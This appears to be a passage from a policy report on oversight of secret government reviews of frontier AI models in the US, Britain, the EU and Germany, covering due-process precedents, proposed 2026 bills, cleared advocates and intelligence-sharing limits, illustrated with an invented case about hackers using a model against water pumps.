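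| Who is taking part? | No, but it could reveal an unreleased model or a target for theft |
| Where is the hacking threshold? | Yes |

In the complaint, Protect Democracy argues that people working on fixes after the Hugging Face attack can't tell whether the government already tests for agents escaping, or whether the government's requirements conflict with their own. Officials could say that they test for escapes without describing any of the tests. A developer would learn little from this that it hadn't already learned from the incident.

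If the benchmark is secret, the threshold should be too, though a developer that gets enough verdicts can work out the threshold. Officials could publish how many models they have reviewed, how many were above the threshold and how long the reviews took. If there are very few developers, even totals might identify a company, so publishing them once or twice a year would be safer than publishing them after each review.

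Whether to name the companies involved depends mostly on timing. While a model is under review, announcing that its developer is taking part would reveal to spies that a powerful new system exists. That reason for secrecy no longer applies once the model is on general sale. The government could then publish the list of trusted partners, and let a company ask to be left off if it could show that publication would do it particular harm. A bank that missed out on early access could at least see which of its competitors had got it.

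## Who can check a decision made on secret grounds?

Even a government that published all its rules would sometimes act on evidence it couldn't publish. Suppose, in the invented pump case, officials get a developer to hold back its new model for two months because of the intercepted messages. The messages might be a hacker's empty boast, or an analyst might have confused the new model with an older one. The developer would lose two months of sales and couldn't find out whether either mistake had happened.

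In December 2026, several outsiders could in principle look into a decision made on secret grounds, but none clearly had both the right to see all the evidence and the power to reverse it.

| Who checks | What exists now | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Notice and unclassified evidence, if the government takes its property | Written reasons, a hearing and an appeal |
| A court | A judge can read secret evidence in private | Fast review of orders that restrict a model |
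| Congress | Secret briefings, mainly for the intelligence committees | Notice of each emergency order within days |
| An inspector general | Access to one agency's files, and the power to report | A duty on reviewers to alert one if they stop reporting |
| A cleared expert panel | None for AI reviews | Outside assessors with clearances |

### What a developer can learn from a wind farm case

The best precedent for an AI developer is the case of Ralls Corporation, which belonged to two Chinese nationals. In 2012 Ralls bought four companies with wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls lost about $6 million, according to Ropes & Gray (2014).

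Ralls sued and won on appeal. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied the constitutional rule of due process, which requires fair procedure before the government takes someone's property. It held that Ralls should have had notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Ralls had been able to send material to CFIUS, but the court wrote that it "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to the government's concerns (quoted in Squire Patton Boggs, 2014).

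The ruling did not require the government to show Ralls any classified evidence, as Jones Day's *DC Circuit Holds That CFIUS Must Provide Due Process* (2014) stresses, and the court could not review the president's judgement that the purchase was a threat. Ralls won the right to respond but not a new decision. The government later gave it unclassified documents, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*, and the two sides settled in 2015.

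In the pump case, the unclassified evidence might be a transcript of a civilian test. The developer could show that the attack code in the transcript doesn't work. But it couldn't point out that the hackers had been talking about an older model, because that mistake is in the intercept, which the developer can't see.

### When the government only asks

An AI developer's rights under *Ralls* depend on how the government acts. If officials order a model off the market, the developer can argue that it has lost property, since it owns the model and has contracts to supply it. If the government uses export controls instead, it would reply that courts have never recognised a right to trade with foreigners. Nobody has settled this question for the June 2026 directive, which ended after 18 days of negotiation. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports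 that Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

A lawsuit over a short ban can continue after the ban ends. The *Ralls* court agreed to consider CFIUS's interim orders even though the president's order had replaced them, because such orders expire too quickly for normal review and could be issued again.

An unreleased model is a harder case. JD Supra notes that Ralls already owned the wind farms, while most buyers go to CFIUS before closing a deal. A developer owns its model from the start but has no customers for it yet, so a court could rule either way.

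*Ralls* helps a company least when the government makes a request. If the company agrees to wait, officials can say that they took nothing from it. To argue otherwise, the company would need evidence that officials threatened it, as it would for a free speech claim. A government that doesn't want to give its reasons therefore has an incentive to request a delay rather than order one.

In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model, formally or informally, while raising the possibility of an export ban (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They also asked what notice a developer gets and what opportunity to rebut or appeal.

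De Mooy proposes writing those rights into the voluntary framework. A developer would get a written explanation with narrow redactions, a stated way to get the restriction lifted and an appeal to a different authority. If the review period ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific law. The administration could promise this without waiting for Congress, although a developer might struggle to enforce the promise.

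### Evidence that only the judge sees

A judge can read classified evidence in private, without the company's lawyers present, as in a freedom of information case. American courts have long done this when groups challenge their designation as terrorist organisations.

A judge can tell whether an official has described an intercept accurately. But judges rarely know enough about AI to ask whether three other public models would write the same code as the model in question, and the person who would ask is excluded from the closed hearing. The government may also invoke the state secrets privilege, which removes the evidence from the case and sometimes ends the case.

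Some judges dislike the use of evidence that one side can't see. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold the app. The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok couldn't see, but the justices said they had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that secret evidence raised obvious constitutional concerns.

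One remedy is to let the company's lawyer see the evidence. Lawyers with security clearances have read secret files in the Guantánamo cases, on condition that they did not reveal the contents to their clients. In 2012 a federal appeals court in California held that the Treasury should have taken a step like this, or written an unclassified summary, when it froze the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon.

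Britain has gone further since 1997 with special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers appointed to represent a person shut out of a secret hearing. The advocate can talk freely with the client before seeing the secret evidence. After that, the advocate normally needs the court's permission to communicate with the client about the case. Canada adopted a similar system in 2008. The nearest American equivalent is a panel of outside lawyers who can advise the court that approves intelligence surveillance but don't represent the target.

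A special advocate representing an AI developer would struggle most with technical questions. In the pump case, the advocate would want to ask the company's engineers whether the hackers' prompt works on the new version, but asking would reveal the prompt. The advocate would need an engineer with security clearance who could run the test independently, preferably one who didn't work for a competitor.

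### Congress sees the evidence in pieces

Members of Congress don't need clearances to see classified information, though their staff do. Deciding which members see what is harder, because oversight is split among committees. The NSA reports mainly to the intelligence and armed services committees, which are used to secret briefings. The Senate's commerce committee and the House's science committee oversee CAISI and NIST, while Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs oversee export controls.

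In the pump case, the intelligence committees could ask whether the intercept was reliable but might know little about how CAISI had tested the model. The commerce committee could ask about the test without ever hearing of the intercept. Each could reasonably conclude that its half of the evidence looked sound. The committees that see the most secrets also don't write most of the rules for AI companies, so what they learn may not affect the law.

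Warner is the vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, yet he had to ask by public letter which agencies decide. In June, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) announced a similar request from two Democrats and two Republicans in the House. They asked for the "evidentiary thresholds" behind the action against Anthropic and gave Commerce eight days to answer.

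Unlike a letter, a subpoena can compel an answer. House Democrats have discussed creating a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they win the chamber, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect them to take control of Congress in January, in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A single committee could hear both halves of the pump case if it had enough staff with security clearances.

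The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override restrictions on models. This would take longer than a vote in one or both chambers, because a 1983 Supreme Court ruling requires Congress to pass a law to cancel an executive decision, and the president can veto that law.

### Inspectors general and cleared panels

An inspector general is an agency's internal watchdog, with access to its records and a duty to report to Congress. The NSA's inspector general could read the intercept, and the Commerce Department's could read the letter to the company and the emails that led to it. Neither can reverse a decision, and an investigation often takes longer than a model stays at the frontier. Inspectors general are more useful for spotting patterns, such as officials delaying one company's models three times on weak evidence.

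Inspectors general have become less independent. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

The five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board are cleared to read classified files on counterterrorism, so they can check claims that the public can't. In 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. But the board's remit doesn't cover AI reviews, and it lost its quorum in 2025 when Trump removed its Democratic members.

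### The bills of 2026

None of the main proposals for testing or restricting frontier models had become law by early December 2026.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would write CAISI into law and have it license independent auditors. In July they introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Hashim and colleagues say Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

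In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on a bill with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. The draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, then published her own framework, which included a federal testing role (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

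Two stronger proposals followed in the autumn, the bipartisan SAFE AI Act in the House and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI, through voluntary standards and benchmarks | Due for reintroduction in the Senate in February |
| Great American AI Act | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors licensed by a new Commerce official | Sent to committee in July; since revised |
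| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill | Commerce could demand proof of reasonable care | Talks stalled in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent auditors, with a licence needed before release | New in the Senate |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the most detailed rules on who checks a restriction. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The first order would be provisional and last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce would then have 30 days to hold it and rule. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it on a new finding.

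The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until Commerce issues a final one, except on certain constitutional grounds. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and Commerce uses its full 30 days, a judge can't consider until day 40 whether the evidence was good enough. Under the bill, an 18-day ban like June's could end before anyone except a hearing officer chosen by Commerce had checked it.

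At the hearing, Commerce would have to show the developer "all information" it had relied on. The clause makes no exception for classified evidence, so as written it requires much more disclosure than *Ralls*. Officials would probably leave the intercept out of their case, or courts might read an exception into the clause. A provision for cleared lawyers would avoid both outcomes.

The bill would also send each order to the commerce and judiciary committees in Congress within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. It would not send the orders to the intelligence committees, which are best placed to judge an intercept. The AI Incident Reporting Act includes the heads of the intelligence committees among the recipients of its notices.

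The bill would be the only legal route for restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't necessarily rule out another letter like June's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a catastrophe by mass casualties or $1 billion of damage, much as California's SB 53 does. If Commerce cited a lesser threat, it could argue that it was free to use export controls again.

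### Would an independent review body be better?

Rasser, who works at the technology policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to turn CAISI into an independent agency. The agency would review models for 30 days before release and could check an urgent threat in 72 hours. A temporary order could follow that check, but it would lapse unless the agency produced independently validated written findings within 30 days.

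Rasser's strongest answer is to the objection about delay. The 30-day review would overlap with tests that developers already run, and the 72-hour check would examine one specific claim about a model the agency already knew. But the agency would need enough staff to meet these deadlines. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 people and cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year. If a small agency missed its deadline, the restriction would lapse even if the model was dangerous.

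Rasser is less convincing on capture, the risk that a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. He argues that the June ban, which apparently began with a tip from Amazon, was worse than anything a statutory agency would produce. The process was certainly poor, but an agency that deals with the same five or six companies every month, and whose staff could earn far more working for them, faces pressure that builds more slowly. Rasser's safeguards include cooling-off periods, several competing evaluators and public funding instead of industry fees. The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire their own auditors, though government auditors would report each year on whether those auditors were independent.

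Politicians can capture an agency too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates its main regulator in a single line and lets the Commerce Secretary appoint that official. The Secretary could also issue an emergency order against that official's advice. Rasser wants fixed, staggered terms for his agency's leaders. Such terms may offer less protection than they used to, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let the president remove members of other independent bodies while their lawsuits over the removals continued.

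The risk of leaks is a weaker objection to a small panel than to a large agency. More than a million Americans already hold Top Secret clearances, so five more readers would add little risk. The company's secrets may need more protection than the government's, because an expert who has studied one developer's unreleased model could later work for another. A foreign intelligence service might refuse to show its reports to any panel, so the panel would have to judge some cases without the most important document.

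## How do Britain and the European Union divide the work?

Britain has no regulator for frontier models, but its model testers work closely with its signals intelligence agency. The European Union (EU) has an AI Office that can fine developers, but the EU has no spies of its own to warn the office about a hostile state's plans.

### Britain's testers and their security partners

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was part of the science ministry until July 2026, when the prime minister split up the ministry. The institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The Cabinet Office is also a civilian department, but it houses the officials who serve the National Security Council, so the institute's staff now work in the same department as some of the main readers of secret intelligence.

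Security agencies have been involved from the start. In September 2023 the director of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British counterpart of the NSA, joined the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. The UK government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech, and would build on the expertise of the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ.

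The institute also works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research arm. According to a ministerial letter from DSIT, the old science ministry, the two work closely together to assess what models can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. Dstl employs people who have handled nerve agents, so it can bring practical experience to assessing a model's recipe, while a university chemist may be able to judge only whether the recipe looks plausible.

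All these bodies are partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, along with Oxford University and Queen's University Belfast, according to Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research*. Much of the laboratory's work is presumably unclassified because academics are involved.

Having the NCSC inside GCHQ saves time because warnings don't have to pass between departments. The analyst who reads an intercept and the adviser who helps hospitals defend themselves have the same employer. But GCHQ also looks for software flaws that it can use against foreign targets. It decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret under a process it published in 2018. The process includes some members from outside GCHQ, and the NCSC's chief executive chairs the senior committee. In the United States, the board that makes these decisions gives the Commerce and Treasury departments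 a vote each.

Ministers have named the institute's partners but don't seem to have given an example of an intercept that led to a test. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gives the most specific public account of joint work. It says the NCSC and UK AISI are working out how the government should respond to an incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies the government normally plans for.

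Disputes between these bodies can now go to a Cabinet committee on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the committee on 30 November 2026 and will chair it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). For example, if GCHQ wanted to keep a finding secret and the health secretary wanted to warn hospitals, ministers could settle the matter there. The announcement did not name the other members. Cabinet committees normally meet in private, so outsiders may never learn what ministers decided.

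### What the institute publishes and withholds

UK AISI now publishes the results of hacking tests for named models, such as Mythos Preview and Kimi K3. It was more guarded in May 2024, when it reported results for five leading models under the names of colours. Since then it has also published research with no obvious link to state secrets, including a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. It keeps the details of some tests confidential so that developers can't prepare for them, and leaves out commercial secrets and anything that touches on national security.

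Some of the AI Security Institute's advice to ministers is also public. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, and the government put the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) online that afternoon. The letter warned about the general direction of AI and revealed no test, threshold or source, so it is hard to compare with the seven-page framework that the White House refuses to release.

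The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request documents from British public bodies, including the department that runs the institute. GCHQ, and therefore the NCSC, is outside the act. Section 23 also exempts information held elsewhere in government if a security body supplied it, directly or indirectly, or if it relates to one. The exemption is absolute, so officials don't have to weigh the public interest or show that release would do harm. They can also refuse to say whether they have the information.

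Suppose UK AISI writes a 40-page report on a model, and two of the pages draw on an NCSC briefing. The department can withhold those two pages without weighing the public interest, even if they contain only harmless information such as a list of common passwords. It needs another reason to withhold the other 38. Section 24 covers national security more generally, but it requires officials to weigh the public interest in publication.

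This rule probably makes the NCSC more willing to talk to the institute. It also means that the public can find out less about either body as the two work more closely together.

### The telecoms model

In British telecoms, a regulator and a partly secret agency already share one job. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires phone and internet companies to identify and reduce security risks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, checks that they do, and can demand information and fine them up to 10% of their turnover. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives Ofcom expert advice when asked, according to the UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice*.

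Ofcom and the NCSC have a memorandum of understanding that sets out their roles and how they work together and share information. According to the UK government's change log for the revised code, the NCSC will keep giving companies technical advice, but it won't report them to Ofcom for breaking the rules or tell them whether their security measures satisfy the law.

The first limit lets an engineer at a phone company describe an embarrassing weakness to the NCSC without handing evidence to Ofcom, which could fine the company. As a result, the government's best technical experts may know about a breach of the rules when Ofcom doesn't, so Ofcom needs its own powers to get information. The second limit prevents a company from defending itself in an enforcement case by claiming that the NCSC had approved its security.

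The NCSC has a more detailed agreement with another regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) covers how the two share information. Edgar reports in *NCSC and ICO Sign Agreement to Partner on Cyber Threat Intelligence* that the ICO gives the NCSC anonymised totals of cyber incidents, and details of a particular incident only if it is nationally significant. The NCSC doesn't pass on to the ICO what an organisation has told it in confidence unless the organisation agrees. The ICO also said it would look favourably on victims of major attacks who had worked with the NCSC, which gives companies a reason to call for help.

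Ofcom has a smaller role when the risk comes from a supplier. Before the act passed, Ofcom said in a joint statement with the NCSC that on high-risk suppliers it would only collect information and report to the minister when instructed. The minister decides, with advice from the NCSC. In July 2020 the government told operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The NCSC had concluded that new American sanctions would make the equipment's security much harder to judge, and it published a summary of its reasoning on the day of the announcement.

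Britain had already spent a decade examining Huawei's products. At a centre in Banbury, Huawei employees with British security clearances looked for flaws in the company's code. A board chaired by the head of the NCSC reported on their work each year, and in 2019 the board could offer only "limited assurance" about the long-term risks. A frontier developer could pay for a similar centre, but using it would be harder than setting it up, because engineers know far more about finding flaws in ordinary code than about finding dangerous behaviour in a model's weights.

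In its *Ofcom security report for the period October 2024 to October 2025*, the UK government says that the telecoms rules are "proving effective" and that Ofcom has no specific policy changes to recommend. This assessment comes from the people who run the system. Ofcom also sends its findings to ministers, and the public version of its first security report has redactions.

To copy this model for AI, Britain would need an equivalent of Ofcom, since the NCSC and UK AISI could already give the technical advice. Enforcement would be harder than it is with phone companies, which can't move their masts abroad. An American developer unhappy with a British fine could delay its next model in Britain or not offer it there at all.

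### Why the EU's AI Office depends on national spies

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act leaves national security to the member states. The act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. It wouldn't cover a system that a French intelligence service built to sort its intercepts, but it would if the police later used the same system to investigate burglaries. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public should keep all its duties under the act even if a spy agency is its biggest customer.

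The exclusion follows from the EU's founding treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The treaties also let a government refuse to supply information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The AI Office can therefore demand documents from OpenAI, but not from Germany's foreign intelligence service. The EU's intelligence centre in Brussels, INTCEN, has no agents or listening stations, depends heavily on what national services choose to send it, and has no role under the AI Act.

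Article 78 requires everyone who applies the act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations, security interests and classified information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. The rules are stricter for some high-risk systems used by police, border and immigration authorities. If disclosing confidential information about one of these systems would endanger security, the authority holding the information must first consult the authority that supplied it. If the police built the system themselves, the technical file stays on their premises, where only inspectors with the right clearance can read it.

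Intelligence services usually expect a veto, which is more than consultation gives them. If a service doubts that the AI Office will keep its report secret, it can withhold it.

The AI Office might also have trouble using a secret report in an enforcement case, because the developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled on sanctions against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman accused of financing terrorism. It held that at least one of the reasons for the sanctions needed enough evidence to support it, and that judges had to disregard any evidence the authorities wouldn't show them. The EU's General Court has since adopted a procedure for considering evidence that the other side can't see, but a national intelligence service would still have to trust judges from other countries with its material.

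A less direct approach might work better. Each member state has a representative on the European AI Board, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. An intelligence service could suggest, through its government, that someone examine how models handle industrial controllers. The AI Office can then test a model itself and rely on its own results, which the developer can see and dispute.

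The main EU-wide channel for information about software flaws runs through ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA has a permanent seat on the forum that advises the Commission and the AI Board on the AI Act, but the forum handles technical advice, not intelligence. ENISA's more useful role comes from the Cyber Resilience Act. From 11 September 2026, that law was due to make manufacturers report flaws that attackers are exploiting, within 24 hours of learning of them, to a national response team and ENISA at the same time. For security reasons, the national team can delay sharing a report with other countries.

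In the pump case, the maker of the controller would have to report the flaw once it learned that hackers were exploiting it, but their boasts alone wouldn't require a report. A new way of getting round an AI model's safeguards might not count as a product flaw if people can use the model only over the internet.

### Germany's new institute

Germany is setting up an institute that could connect its security agencies with the AI Office. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI Safety and Security Institute, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. Chancellor Friedrich Merz leads the council, which includes ministers and representatives of the security agencies, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

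Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute is for now a virtual institution with no permanent legal form. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "nucleus" of staff and resources from two existing bodies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) for security and the Federal Network Agency for safety. The BSI is a civilian agency under the interior ministry. Unlike the NCSC, it isn't part of an intelligence service, so its staff can't simply ask colleagues in the same organisation about intercepted communications.

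The institute won't regulate anything, and interest groups wanted it kept clearly apart from the regulators so that developers would trust it. But both of its parent bodies are regulators, and a developer that confides in the institute in its early phase is probably confiding in those regulators' employees. The NCSC dealt with this problem by promising not to report phone companies to Ofcom. Germany may need a similar promise until the institute has its own staff. Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of a limited company owned by the federal government, partly because it could pay more flexibly.

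The institute's remit is also unsettled. Pralle and colleagues read the council's decision as mainly about cybersecurity, while outside proposals add biological, chemical and nuclear risks and loss of control over AI. Under those proposals, the institute would regularly assess the situation for the whole government. The government itself plans a structured way to pass security-relevant findings to businesses and civil society, which sounds much like writing tearlines. By August, German officials were already in touch with the AI Office and with the British and French institutes. The German services that own secret information presumably still decide what those officials may tell the AI Office about it.

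### What stops information at the border

Intelligence services normally share a report on condition that the recipient asks before passing it on. This is often called the third-party rule or the control principle, and the EU's agreement with Britain on classified information contains a version of it. The rule can also apply within the receiving country. If the NSA sends GCHQ a report about a model, GCHQ may need American consent before showing it to UK AISI, let alone to the BSI.

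The encryption warning of December 2026, which the NCSC received from its American partner, is a likely example. If a German official had asked privately which algorithms were affected, the NCSC would presumably have had to check with Washington before answering.

British judges tested the control principle in 2010. The case concerned seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident formerly held at Guantánamo Bay. The foreign secretary argued that publishing them would break the principle and might lead the United States to share less. The Court of Appeal ordered publication anyway, partly because an American court had already made public findings about his treatment. The ruling showed security agencies that a partner's courts could disclose intelligence they had shared. In 2013 Parliament changed the law to stop people from using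 this kind of case to obtain sensitive intelligence.

The US government can also hold back the model itself. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organisations without giving it to the British institute. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models.

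UK AISI could do little about the decision. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Americans had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government said the institute was testing the latest models.

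Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the institute may have gone without access for longer. The American concern was reasonable, since a model that can find holes in American networks is sensitive to share with anyone before the holes are fixed. But it justifies only a short delay, and British testers have found weaknesses in safeguards that the developers had missed. The episode also partly answered Conner's question about whether American reviews could stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments, since a request was enough to do so for a few weeks.

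Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of independent testing firms and to become an honest broker in technical research, since it belongs to neither AI superpower. This would make it more useful to other countries, but it could not learn what an unreleased model can do by studying public ones.

Regulators can share information more easily when it comes from companies. In Ofcom's *Joint statement on international cooperation in telecoms sector*, the telecoms authorities of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand promise to exchange information on new threats and fraud techniques, including the risks of AI in telecoms. The same five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The regulators must still protect company secrets, but they don't need an intelligence agency's permission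 to warn each other about a new type of text message fraud.

### Joint tests

The AI institutes have a network too, founded in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members have run several joint tests, mainly to find out whether different teams get the same result.

The first exercise, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, a model anyone could download. The teams found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the score. A second exercise tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. In a third exercise in 2025, members tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking. Shared software helps with this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, UK AISI's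 free testing tool.

None of these exercises required governments to share secrets. The models were available to everybody and the tests didn't depend on intelligence reports, so no government had to ask another for permission. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came closer to a real security review, but the model's developer was about to publish its weights. Ten governments have shown through the network that they can agree on how to run a test, but not that they would share the results of a secret one.

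### Compared with the United States

| | United States | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Security agencies, coordinated by the White House | The Cabinet Office, with UK AISI and the NCSC | The civilian AI Office |
| What is published | The executive order and some test results, but not the framework or hacking threshold | Many test results and some advice, but little about work with GCHQ | The law and the code of practice; companies' reports stay confidential |
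| Who can compel disclosure | The FTC and state attorneys general, for suspected breaches of the law | Nobody specifically for frontier models; Ofcom and the ICO in their own fields | The AI Office |

Leadership in Britain and the United States differs less than it appears in the table. Britain's prime minister chairs the new Cabinet committee, while the Director of National Intelligence chairs the American Super Intelligence Force. But both bodies answer to a head of government, and in both countries a signals agency holds the most sensitive knowledge about hackers. Only the EU has put civilians in charge without giving them a security partner.

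Britain publishes more about American models than the United States does, even though it depends heavily on American goodwill. Publishing may be easier for UK AISI because it has no power to restrict a model. A bad score embarrasses the developer but doesn't stop a sale, so neither the institute nor the developer has to argue about secret evidence in court.

Powers to compel disclosure are changing. According to The Straits Times, the Super Intelligence Force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, though the force has no legal power of its own to enforce this. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services such as hospitals and water companies report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government is considering whether to cover serious AI incidents and near misses too. Depending on how ministers write that part, the duty could apply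 to a hospital that uses an AI agent but not to the company that trained it.

In the pump case, GCHQ could tell cleared staff at UK AISI how the hackers had worded their prompt, and the testers could try it the same day. If the model wrote the attack code, Britain could only ask the developer to wait. The AI Office could order the developer to fix the model and could publish a decision based on its own tests. But a national intelligence service would first have to hint that pumps were worth testing.
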